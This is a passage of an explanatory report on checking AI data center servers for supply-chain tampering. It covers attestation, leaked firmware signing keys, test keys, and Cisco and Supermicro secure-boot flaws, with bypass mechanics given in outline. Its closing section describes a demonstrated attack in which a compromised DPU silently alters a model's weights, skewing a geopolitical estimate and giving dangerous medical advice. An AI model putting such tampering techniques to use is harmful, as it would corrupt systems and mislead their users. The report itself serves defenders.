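That exclusion leaves a gap for the buyer of 1,000 new servers. Someone who had an Intel server for a few days in transit would control its hardware and software, which is all TEE.fail requires. They could extract its certification key, remove the interposer and send the server on. The server would arrive physically intact, so even a careful inspection would find nothing. Once the buyer endorsed the chip's identifier, the attacker could use the copied key to forge reports that appeared to come from inside the buyer's data center. Sakurai suggests using functions such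 as Intel's SGX Factory Reset, before a machine enters service, to reset identity data that an attacker could abuse. The buyer should do this before signing any endorsement.

### What each check catches

The table below assumes that the buyer does each check properly and that the factory's records and the makers' keys are sound. "Parts list" means comparing the server's inventory with its platform certificate. "Key challenge" covers any part that signs a nonce, whether its key comes from fuses, a PUF or an added security chip. "Inspection" means opening the server and comparing the board with its hardware bill of materials. Supplier accreditation has no column because it examines companies, not the delivered server.

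| Tampering | Parts list | Key challenge | Firmware measurements | Custody controls | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part swapped for one with a different serial number | Caught | Sometimes caught, if the part has a key | Missed, if the firmware is the same | Sometimes caught | Sometimes caught |
| Part swapped for one with a copied serial number | Missed | Sometimes caught, if the part has a key | Missed, if the part has no measured code | Sometimes caught | Sometimes caught |
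| Altered firmware that a trusted part measures | Missed | Sometimes caught, if the key depends on the firmware | Caught | Sometimes caught | Missed |
| Altered firmware that nothing measures | Missed | Missed | Missed | Sometimes caught | Missed |
| Added chip that only listens | Missed | Missed | Missed | Sometimes caught | Sometimes caught |
| Interposer that relays honest answers | Missed | Missed | Missed | Sometimes caught | Sometimes caught |
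| Changed wiring or passive part | Missed | Missed | Sometimes caught, if it changes a measured setting | Sometimes caught | Sometimes caught |
| Attestation key copied in transit, with the server left unchanged | Missed | Missed | Missed | Sometimes caught | Missed |
| Malicious circuit built into a genuine chip | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

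## What if the factory, the signing key or the root of trust is compromised?

A malicious circuit inside a genuine chip passes every check because the maker certified the chip without knowing about the circuit. A server altered before the OEM signs its certificate can pass for the same reason. An attacker can also steal the signing key or exploit a flaw in the root of trust. In all these cases, the signatures are valid, so the buyer's software accepts hardware it should reject.

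### Tampering before the signature

Suppose a worker at the board factory solders a counterfeit BMC chip onto one of the 1,000 motherboards. The OEM's software reads the chip's serial number and adds it to the server's parts list, which the OEM then signs. When the server arrives, the serial number matches the signed list, because the list describes the altered machine. A firmware manifest fails in the same way if an intruder changes the code before the maker hashes it.

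Outsiders can sometimes look for altered firmware by comparing releases. After criminals broke into the computer maker MSI in 2023, the firmware security company Binarly searched all the firmware on MSI's website for suspicious differences from earlier releases. Binarly concluded that the intruders had not planted malicious code (*Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys*, 2023). This method can reveal a large, unexplained addition but could miss a small change that looks like part of an ordinary update.

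A hardware buyer has a better chance of detecting a compromise if several companies keep separate signed records and send them directly to the buyer. The chip maker lists each chip's serial number or public key and the customer that bought it. The board maker lists the chips on each board and photographs or X-rays it. The OEM lists the parts in the finished server.

| Tampering | Record that could reveal it | What would hide it |
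|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit BMC chip fitted at the board factory | The chip maker's, which has no such chip | A serial number copied from a genuine chip, unless someone notices that two boards have it |
| BMC chip replaced at the OEM's plant | The board maker's, which has a different number | An accomplice at the board maker |
| Network card swapped, and the OEM's list edited to match | The card maker's, if it sold that card to someone else | A replacement from the OEM's own stock |
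| Chip added to the board at the factory | The board maker's images, compared with the design | False images from the board maker |
| Malicious circuit inside a chip | None | The circuit is already hidden |

An attack is much harder if it needs an accomplice at every company. If the chance of recruiting one is 10% at each of three companies, and the attempts are independent, the chance of recruiting all three is 0.1%. But if one contract manufacturer both builds the board and assembles the server, a single manager could falsify two of the three records. The protection also disappears if the OEM copies the other companies' data into its own certificate and discards their signatures, because an OEM insider can then edit everything. A government that can compel all three companies to cooperate would also defeat the arrangement.

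### The MSI leak

A thief with the maker's signing key doesn't need an accomplice in the factory. The extortion group that attacked MSI claimed to have taken 1.5 terabytes of data and demanded $4 million, according to Computing's *Intel BootGuard private keys leaked after MSI hack, report*. It later began publishing the data. Matrosov and Pagani (2025), in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, count 27 private keys for signing firmware, which affected 57 products, and four for Intel Boot Guard, which affected 116. (Binarly's 2023 analysis gives 166 for Boot Guard, probably a typing error, since the other two sources agree on 116.)

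Boot Guard protects the first firmware that an Intel computer runs. Before that firmware starts, a program signed by Intel makes three checks:

1. It compares the OEM's root public key with a hash stored in the chipset's fuses.
2. It uses the root key to check a signed key manifest, which contains the hash of a second public key.
3. It uses the second key to check a signed boot policy, which contains the hash of the first block of firmware.

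A thief with the private keys can alter the firmware, put its new hash in a boot policy and sign the policy. Boot Guard then accepts the altered firmware. The thief still has to write it to the server's flash chip, which someone could do while the server is in transit.

Attestation might still catch the altered firmware, unless the altered block is also the code that takes the first measurement.

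Other companies have lost Boot Guard keys too. In 2022, someone posted 6 gigabytes of Lenovo-related firmware data on GitHub, including five private keys. Matrosov and Pagani link the leak to 47 products from Lenovo, Intel and the server maker Super Micro. In 2025, researchers found two private keys in a firmware update that the laptop maker Clevo had published. Matrosov and Pagani then found the same keys in use in 15 firmware images for Gigabyte devices, so Clevo's mistake had also exposed Gigabyte's customers. CERT/CC's *Clevo UEFI firmware embedded BootGuard keys compromising Clevo's implementation of BootGuard* (2025), a notice from a vulnerability coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, reports that Clevo had apparently withdrawn the update but had not announced a remedy.

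### Test keys in finished products

Attackers could exploit PKfail, a flaw that Binarly announced in July 2024, without breaking into an OEM. The flaw concerns secure boot in UEFI, the standard for the main firmware in most servers. UEFI's version of secure boot relies on a master key called the *Platform Key*, and whoever has the private half can change which software the computer is allowed to start.

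OEMs are supposed to generate this key in a *hardware security module*, a device that signs files but doesn't let anyone copy out the key. AMI, which supplies firmware code to many OEMs, gave its customers test keys for development, with names such as "DO NOT TRUST - AMI Test PK". Many OEMs left these keys in finished products. CERT/CC's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) explains that nothing in the process automatically rejected keys with such names.

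One of the private keys was on GitHub from January to June 2023. The file was encrypted, but with a four-character password, according to Schneier on Security's *Compromising the Secure Boot Process* (2024).

Security Boulevard's *PKfail* (2024) put the number of affected products at 813. In an October 2025 presentation, Matrosov and Pagani reported that 10% of 80,000 firmware images, collected over more than ten years, contained test keys. They found 22 different test keys. The one leaked on GitHub was in 364 products from Acer, Dell, Fujitsu, Gigabyte, Intel, Lenovo and Supermicro. Fujitsu told CERT/CC that its affected products were data center servers.

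Users have also uploaded 13,125 images to Binarly's free checking service, and 1,380 (10.5%) contained untrusted keys. People who suspect a problem are more likely to upload an image, but the figure is close to the one from Binarly's own collection. Pagani (2024), in *PKfail Two Months Later*, traced some of the keys in the uploaded images to AMI's competitors Insyde and Phoenix. One Insyde key from 2011 was still in devices on sale in 2024.

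A server with a test key can pass attestation because the OEM's reference values describe the server as shipped, including the test key. Anyone who checks can easily find the problem, though, because the key's name shows that it is a test key.

AMD made a similar mistake with a key that protects its processors' microcode, the code that controls how a processor carries out instructions. Google researchers discovered that AMD had used an example key from a NIST publication across several generations of processors. An attacker who already had high privileges on a server could therefore forge a microcode update that the processor would accept.

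### Why revocation is slow

An OEM can replace a Platform Key with a firmware update, and Microsoft and its partners released a tool for doing so. Matrosov and Pagani found test keys in almost no firmware released in 2025, which suggests that the industry has largely stopped shipping them.

A leaked Boot Guard key is much harder to deal with. The OEM stores the hash of its root key in one-time fuses so that an attacker can't replace the key with their own. This also prevents the OEM from replacing a stolen key in machines it has already sold, so the owner's only complete remedy is new hardware. Matrosov and Pagani still found leaked Boot Guard keys in firmware released in 2025, not counting the Clevo leak.

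Revocation can be slow even without fuses. UEFI firmware keeps a list of programs that it must not start, and every computer needs each update to the list. In July 2024, Microsoft added entries that blocked a known way around secure boot. The UEFI Forum, the body behind the standard, distributed a separate copy of the list to other companies, which lacked the new entries for about six months. Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* warns that some firmware fails to update its lists and that an update can make a computer ask for its disk recovery key. Administrators therefore have reason to test updates before installing them widely.

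A program can remain trusted long after its flaws are found. *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot*, from the security company ESET, describes 11 old versions of the shim, a small program signed by Microsoft that lets Linux start under secure boot. Attackers could use them to run malicious code on any computer that trusted Microsoft's 2011 certificate for third-party software. CERT/CC explains that several vendors had made their own copies of early shims and never fixed them after others found the flaws. ESET reported the shims in February 2026, and Microsoft revoked them on June 9.

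Revoking a certificate authority affects far more devices. If a thief steals the key of the authority that certified all 8,000 GPUs in the order, revoking the authority's certificate will block any counterfeits. It will also make the genuine GPUs fail attestation, unless the maker can prove which certificates it issued before the theft.

### The Cisco trust anchor flaw

A root of trust can also fail without anyone losing a key. In 2019, the security company Red Balloon announced Thrangrycat, a flaw in the secure boot hardware of Cisco network equipment. SC Media's *‘Thrangrycat’ flaw in millions of Cisco devices could enable ‘Secure Boot’ bypass* reported that millions of devices were vulnerable, including some on government and military networks.

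Cisco's design relied on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits depend on a configuration file. According to CERT/CC's *Cisco Trust Anchor module (TAm) improperly checks code* (2019), an attacker could alter this file to bypass secure boot, and the change would persist. The attacker first needed high privileges on the device. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2019-012* (2019) warned that an attacker might gain those privileges over the network through a separate flaw in Cisco's web interface. It added that an attack could leave the device unusable until the owner replaced the hardware.

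In an advisory reproduced in Firmware Security's *Cisco Secure Boot Hardware Tampering Vulnerability* (2019), Cisco attributed the flaw to a faulty check in the code that updates the FPGA and offered no workaround. Owners therefore depended on Cisco for a repair, and SC Media noted that an attacker who exploited the flaw before the repair might be able to block later updates to the configuration file. According to Tenable's *Thrangrycat*, Red Balloon said the flaw bypassed the Trust Anchor module, the foundation of Cisco's secure boot, but Cisco denied that it affected the module.

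### Three rounds of fixes at Supermicro

Researchers at NVIDIA discovered a flaw in how Supermicro's BMCs check new firmware, and Supermicro fixed it in January 2025. Ivanov (2025) explains in *Broken Trust* that the new firmware file contains a table of its own signed regions. The BMC reads the regions in the order listed, hashes them together and checks the signature on the result.

Suppose the genuine file consists of parts A, B and C. An attacker moves B to unused space in the file, puts malicious code X where B was, and edits the table to point to B's new location. The BMC then checks

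H(A, B, C)

which matches the maker's signature, but it runs A, X and C. The attacker needs administrative access to the BMC, which an integrator's or reseller's technician may well have.

Ivanov, a Binarly researcher, found a way around Supermicro's fix and also found a similar flaw in boards that used another form of the table. On the X13SEM-F board, he replaced 512 bytes of the BMC's operating system, and the BMC accepted and ran the altered version. Supermicro advertised a hardware root of trust for this board, but the root of trust checked only the bootloader when the BMC started. A measurement that covered only the bootloader would also have looked normal.

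Supermicro issued fixes for both problems in September 2025, and Binarly defeated both. The new check on the X13SEM-F required the table to include an entry covering the table's own location. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) describes adding an entry that covered only the table's first byte, which satisfied the check even though the rest of the table could still be changed.

Supermicro released a third set of fixes in January 2026. It lists about 120 affected boards and modules across several product generations, and is not aware of any malicious use. Ivanov confirmed that the new firmware blocks the known attacks on the two boards he examined, because it accepts signed regions only at fixed locations. He was still concerned that Supermicro had not replaced its signing keys, and that on the X13SEM-F the new check runs in the BMC's ordinary operating system, where an attacker with full control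 might be able to skip it. A later Supermicro bulletin describes another serious BMC flaw, in the email settings, that could permanently compromise the controller.

Binarly sells tools for finding such flaws, but Supermicro confirmed each one. Attackers have also used malicious BMC firmware before. Ars Technica's *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware* describes ILObleed, which repeatedly wiped the disks of HP servers and remained even after the operating system was reinstalled and the drives were replaced. HP had fixed the underlying flaw four years earlier, but the victims had not installed the update.

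### Which remedies address which failure?

| Remedy | Failure it mainly addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Independent records | Tampering before signing | Collusion, and malicious circuits inside chips |
| Hardware security module | Theft of signing keys | An intruder who makes the module sign a malicious file |
| Split control, with two people approving each signature | Misuse of signing keys | A malicious change that neither person notices |
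| Public log of certificates | Certificates issued with a stolen key | False information in a certificate that the maker issued |
| Short certificate chain | Theft of an authority's key | Theft of the keys that remain |
| Replaceable keys | Lasting damage from a leak | Devices that nobody updates |
| Outside audit | Flaws in the root of trust and careless handling of keys | Anything the auditor misses or the maker changes later |

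A hardware security module would have prevented several of these leaks at little cost, because the keys were in ordinary files that people could copy or publish by accident. An intruder could still use the module without copying the key, and split control helps guard against that. Split control can also help against tampering before signing if two teams build the firmware separately from the same source code and sign only if their hashes match. This would expose an altered build computer, but not a back door in the source code.

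A *public log* would let makers detect forged certificates. The log's operator hashes each certificate, combines the hashes in pairs and repeats this until one hash remains. Changing or deleting an old entry changes that final hash. A buyer can confirm that a certificate is in a log of a million entries with only 20 hashes, because

log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20

The buyer's software would reject any platform certificate missing from the log. A thief with the OEM's key would then have to publish each forgery there, and the OEM could find certificates it had never issued. After a theft, older entries would also show which certificates were safe to keep. For this to work, the OEM has to watch the log, and independent observers have to confirm that the operator shows everyone the same version.

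Web browsers already rely on logs like this for websites, but there seems to be no public equivalent for the certificates that manufacturers issue for servers. Manufacturers might object that the number of entries would reveal their sales. Incomplete records are already a problem for shims. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Eleven Vulnerable UEFI Shims Enable Secure Boot Bypass*, an open catalog of shims submitted for signing goes back only to 2017, and nobody knows how many older ones computers still trust.

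One reason to keep a chain short is that each added authority has a key that can be stolen. If each key has a 1% chance of theft in a year, independently of the others, the chance of losing at least one is 2.0% with two authorities and 3.9% with four. But removing the intermediate authorities can be a mistake, because they let the maker keep the root key offline and replace a lower key after a theft. A similar tradeoff applies to the number of keys at the same level. Matrosov and Pagani found seven different Platform Keys in Acer's firmware from 2021 to 2025 and 178 in Lenovo's. Acer has fewer keys to protect, but the theft of one would affect more products than the theft of one of Lenovo's.

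Chip makers can make fused keys replaceable by storing the hashes of several keys and adding a separate fuse to retire each one. With four keys, the OEM could retire three leaked keys and still have one to sign with. It would have to store the spare keys separately, or one break-in could expose all four.

An audit of a factory's procedures would probably not have found Supermicro's flaw, because finding it required someone to study the code and try to defeat it. The researchers also had to check the code again after each fix. If they had stopped after the January 2025 update, BMCs would still have accepted altered firmware.

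### What the buyer has to take on the maker's word

Checking a delivered server cannot rule out that someone has copied the maker's private key. The maker may not know either, since a copied key still works normally. Buyers also depend on the maker to say which products a leak affects. In May 2023, Supermicro stated in its *Security Center* that the reported leak of Boot Guard keys did not affect its products, based on its own analysis of how it creates and uses keys. Two months later, Binarly named Supermicro among the affected companies and reported finding a key from the 2022 leak in its devices. Supermicro may have been referring only to the MSI leak, but its statement gave customers no way to check. A customer could have hired a specialist to compare the public keys in its servers with the leaked ones.

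Checking a key against known leaks doesn't help if the key has not leaked publicly. Matrosov and Pagani found a BMC certificate labeled "DO NOT TRUST" on some Supermicro servers, with signs that the factory had stored the matching public key in memory that can't be rewritten. Supermicro replied that nobody had leaked the private key and that it protected its test keys as carefully as its production keys. The researchers agreed that the key had not leaked but doubted that the test keys were so well protected. Only Supermicro could show how it stored those keys.

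The buyer also has to believe that the server was clean when the OEM signed its certificate and that the chips' read-only code works as documented. A contract can't prove any of this, but it can specify who pays if the maker's claims are wrong. The buyer could require the OEM to keep its signing keys in hardware security modules, report any theft promptly and replace motherboards if a fused key leaks. Without the replacement term, the buyer might have to pay for 1,000 new motherboards or keep using servers that accept firmware signed by a thief.

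## How would a data center check a delivery of AI servers?

The buyer cannot see how the OEM stores its signing keys, but it can examine the 1,000 servers when they arrive. Electronic checks are cheap enough to run on every server, so most of them come first, and technicians then open a sample of the cases. Delay is expensive. If each server costs $300,000 and the buyer writes it off over five years, the order loses about $164,000 in value for every day it sits idle:

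1,000 × $300,000 ÷ (5 × 365) ≈ $164,000

The manager who promised computing power by a certain date will feel that pressure most, so someone else, here the security lead, should have the authority to reject a server.

| Step | What a failure may mean | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | A supplier won't provide a record that a later check needs | Purchasing manager and security lead, before signing |
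| Custody record | Somebody had unrecorded access to the servers | Security lead |
| Isolated network | A server is contacting an attacker, or looking for updates | Security lead, after network staff trace the address |
| Certificate check | A swapped part, or an undocumented upgrade | Security lead, with evidence from the integrator |
| Component attestation | A counterfeit, a broken part or a missing certificate | Security lead, with help from the part's maker |
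| Firmware comparison | Altered or outdated firmware, or a missing manifest | Security lead, with help from the firmware's maker |
| Physical inspection | An added or altered component | Senior executive, because the whole order is now in doubt |
| Checks in service | Later tampering, or an unapproved update or repair | The verifier blocks the server, and the security lead decides whether it returns |

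### From the contract to the firmware check

Some buyers simplify the contract by requiring suppliers to meet a published standard. A Paraguayan tender for modular data centers requires registration under SCS 9001 for critical equipment, according to TIA, the industry association that developed this supply chain standard. Registration accredits only the supplier, so the buyer still needs signed parts lists and the right to reject individual servers. If an OEM refuses to supply the lists, the buyer has to choose another OEM or give up the certificate check.

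When the trucks arrive, receiving staff compare the seals, weights and handover log with the records the integrator sent separately. They set aside the 24 servers that spent 14 hours unobserved at a depot. Technicians should open all 24 before connecting them to power, since an implant could start working as soon as it has electricity.

Staff connect the other 976 servers, and the management ports of their BMCs, to an isolated network. The BMCs start running when someone plugs in the power cable. NVIDIA warns that BMCs often run outside ordinary security monitoring, and that a compromise can be difficult or impossible to detect. The network needs one route out, because NVIDIA's verifier queries an online service for revoked certificates. The buyer can allow only the verifier to use this route. Staff set aside any server that tries to reach another address. If no server tries, that is only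 weak evidence that they are safe, because one of the NSA's beacons made contact only after several months.

Suppose 30 servers fail the certificate check. In 26, the network card differs from the factory list, and the integrator says it replaced the cards but forgot to issue delta certificates. A dishonest integrator would say the same, so the security lead should ask for work orders dated before shipment and have the card maker confirm who bought those serial numbers. The other four servers contain memory modules that nobody can explain. The buyer should reject those servers instead of replacing the modules, since whoever opened the cases could have changed something else.

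Next, every part with a key signs a nonce. A GPU that doesn't respond may simply be broken. An invalid signature suggests a counterfeit or a fault, while a valid signature from a GPU that isn't on the factory list suggests a genuine part from someone else's order. In all three cases, the verifier blocks the server. The OEM should not determine the cause alone, because its own factory may be responsible.

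Staff restart each server before comparing its firmware with the manifests, so that the measurements are current. If a server has an official but outdated version, they can update it and test again. If a hash matches no manifest, they should copy the flash chip's contents before reinstalling the firmware, because reinstalling would destroy the evidence. They need to attach a reader directly to the chip, since malicious firmware could supply a false copy. The comparison should also cover settings, especially those that control which devices can read the server's memory.

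### How many servers should the buyer open?

Suppose 5 of the 1,000 servers contain an added chip, and an inspector who opens one of them always finds it. If the buyer opens *n* servers at random, the chance of finding at least one altered server is

P = 1 − C(995, *n*) ÷ C(1000, *n*)

where C again counts combinations and the fraction is the chance that every opened server is clean. If inspectors miss half of the altered servers they open, the formula becomes approximately

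P ≈ 1 − (1 − 0.5 × *n* ÷ 1000)⁵

| Servers opened | Chance of finding one if inspectors never miss | Chance if they miss half |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 5% |
| 100 | 41% | 23% |
| 450 | 95% | 72% |
| 900 | Over 99.99% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 97% |

Opening 20 servers, as in the example contract, would therefore probably miss the tampering. Opening 450 at an hour each would take five technicians more than two weeks. If the attacker altered only one server, even inspectors who never overlook tampering would have to open 950 for a 95% chance of finding it.

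The last column also assumes that each miss is independent. If the attacker hid the chips under heat sinks and the inspectors never remove heat sinks, they will miss all five even if they open all 1,000 servers. Planting harmless chips on a few boards beforehand would show how many the inspectors miss.

Opening servers that there is reason to suspect can work much better than opening a random sample. A random sample of 24 has about an 11% chance of including at least one of the five tampered servers. If the tampering happened at the depot, the 24 servers from that truck would include all five. The contract also provides for a random sample because an attacker might have worked elsewhere.

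If an inspector finds an added chip, the buyer should preserve that server as evidence and stop accepting the others. Sampling is no longer enough, because the buyer now has to find every altered server or return the order.

### Network switches

A switch handles traffic from many servers, so an attacker may gain more by altering a switch than a server. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that training clusters exchange extremely large volumes of data internally, which makes it less useful to divide the network into guarded sections or inspect traffic.

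The order's 8,000 network cards need at least 125 switches with 64 ports each, and more in practice because switches also connect to one another. At an hour each, technicians could open 125 switches in less than a third of the time needed for 450 servers, so the buyer can reasonably inspect them all. The buyer also needs a factory parts list and a firmware comparison for the switches, and has to negotiate these separately because Dell's and HPE's certificate programs for servers don't cover another company's switches.

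Staff should check the switches before the servers and build the isolated network from equipment they have already accepted. A compromised switch can't forge a server's signature, but it could forward a nonce to another machine or hide a server's attempt to contact an outside address. If a switch later fails a check, staff should retest any servers they tested with it.

### Checks in service, repairs and returned parts

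Wisehart says many operators trust a server indefinitely once they have admitted it, and recommends checking it at every restart. If the server's measurements are wrong, the operator's certificate authority does not issue it a certificate, and the rest of the fleet rejects its connections. The operator can also encrypt the server's disk so that the TPM releases the key only when the measurements are right.

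Wisehart says that doing this for a whole organization is a "tremendous undertaking" because it affects how the operator builds and distributes firmware and operating systems. To handle updates, the operator can sign a policy that lets the TPM accept the new measurements. Either the server or a central authority can hold the signing key. A central authority seems safer, since an attacker who controls a server could use a key stored there to approve malicious firmware.

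Less is publicly known about acceptance testing at the largest operators. The public information on Google's and Microsoft's own security chips, and on Meta's use of Intel's factory records, doesn't include how many new AI servers fail a check. Cybersecurity News (2026) recommends that operators that rent out servers recheck the BMC firmware between customers, because one customer could leave altered firmware for the next.

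Repairs keep bringing in new hardware. If 2% of the order's 50,000 parts fail each year, technicians will install 1,000 replacements a year, or about 19 a week. They should test each one in a spare server on the isolated network, and somebody other than the installer should approve the delta certificate. The contract should also state whether the maker may send refurbished parts, because an identity check won't flag them.

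When technicians remove a part, they should delete its key from the list of accepted devices. Otherwise, a thief who obtains a discarded GPU could use it to answer challenges on behalf of a fake. Technicians should also erase or destroy any drive before it leaves the building. If a maker repairs a part and sends it back, staff should treat it as a new delivery, even if the serial number is the same, because it has been through another workshop and carrier. If the part has a new identity key, the maker may have replaced a chip, and the security lead should confirm this with the maker before accepting the part.

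### RAND's security levels

A company that trains leading AI models may face more capable attackers than most server buyers do. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organization RAND, lists 38 ways attackers could steal a model's weights, the numbers set during training. These include attacks through the equipment a company uses and through vendors with access to its information.

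RAND divides attackers into five categories by their resources and sets a security level for each. It generally assigns a defense to the lowest level at which attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it protects against. How much a company should demand of its hardware suppliers therefore depends on which attackers it expects to face. The experts RAND consulted disagreed widely about how feasible supply chain attacks are. RAND also warns that most operations by the best-resourced states never become public, so the small number of known hardware attacks is weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

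*SL5 Standard for AI Security* develops requirements for the highest of RAND's security levels. Its first revision focuses on work that companies must plan years ahead, including hardware procurement, and refers to NIST SP 800-161 for the hardware supply chain. An accompanying page, *Security Architecture*, explains that buying current equipment is not enough because memory isolation in NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depends on the processor's trusted execution environment, and commercial threat models exclude physical attacks.

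RAND has since applied similar levels to research ideas. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues conclude that protection from highly capable states could require isolated facilities and supply chains divided into compartments. Some measures might take years to prepare and need government support, so a company that waits until the servers arrive may be too late to reach these levels.

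General guidance for AI data centers is less settled. NIST has drafted SP 800-239 and invited comments until September 25, 2026, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

### Changing a model's answers through the hardware

In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium demonstrated what an attacker could do to an AI model by compromising the server it runs on. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes NVIDIA as a partner in the work. The researchers used an NVIDIA computing platform, but Eclypsium says other companies' hardware could be vulnerable too.

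The attacker needs access to the BMC or to a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor, and certain protections must be off. An attacker who controls the DPU can then read and change code and data in the server's memory (Kalaycı, 2026, *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir*). The researchers altered a model's weights remotely, which raised its estimate of the probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another test, the altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. The attack took less than a minute and users saw no sign of it, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026).

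Eclypsium also warns in its report that a subtle change could lead a model to write insecure software (recounted in Geller, 2026, *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*). This might be harder to notice than bad medical advice, because the flawed code could still work.

Whether acceptance testing would have caught the attack depends on how the attacker got in.

| Route | Would the buyer's checks catch it? |
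|---|---|
| Malicious BMC or DPU firmware installed before delivery | Yes, if a trusted part measures the firmware and the buyer has a reference value |
| Memory protections switched off before delivery | Only if the buyer compares those settings as well as the code |
| Break-in over the network after acceptance | No, though later checks might find altered firmware or settings |
| Weights changed only in memory | No, because the stored model and the startup measurements stay the same |

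The change to the weights is the hardest part to detect. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes Eclypsium explaining that a privileged component can alter a model after the normal checks finish. Restarting the server and reloading the model should remove the change, but an attacker who still controls the DPU could make it again.

An operator could use a device that the suspect DPU can't control to periodically hash the weights in memory and compare the result with a hash of the original file. It could also ask the model a fixed set of questions and look for unexpected answers, though an attacker might change only the answers to other questions. The research organization MITRE has proposed a framework for continuous attestation that checks the running system separately from the hardware and the installed software, according to the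 Cloud Security Alliance.

NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this route. Eclypsium answered that protections work only if operators configure and use them properly. The two positions are compatible, because the demonstration required the protections to be off. The demonstration is good evidence of what a badly configured server allows, but it does not show how many data centers leave their servers that way.

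Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the result because it sells firmware checks and continuous monitoring for AI servers. It also joined NVIDIA's program for startups in December 2025, and NVIDIA has announced its own security platform for AI agents. However, two independent hardware security experts reviewed the findings for CNN and considered them credible. A buyer can act on the findings without either company's new products by adding the memory-protection settings to its acceptance checks and testing them again after every repair or firmware update.
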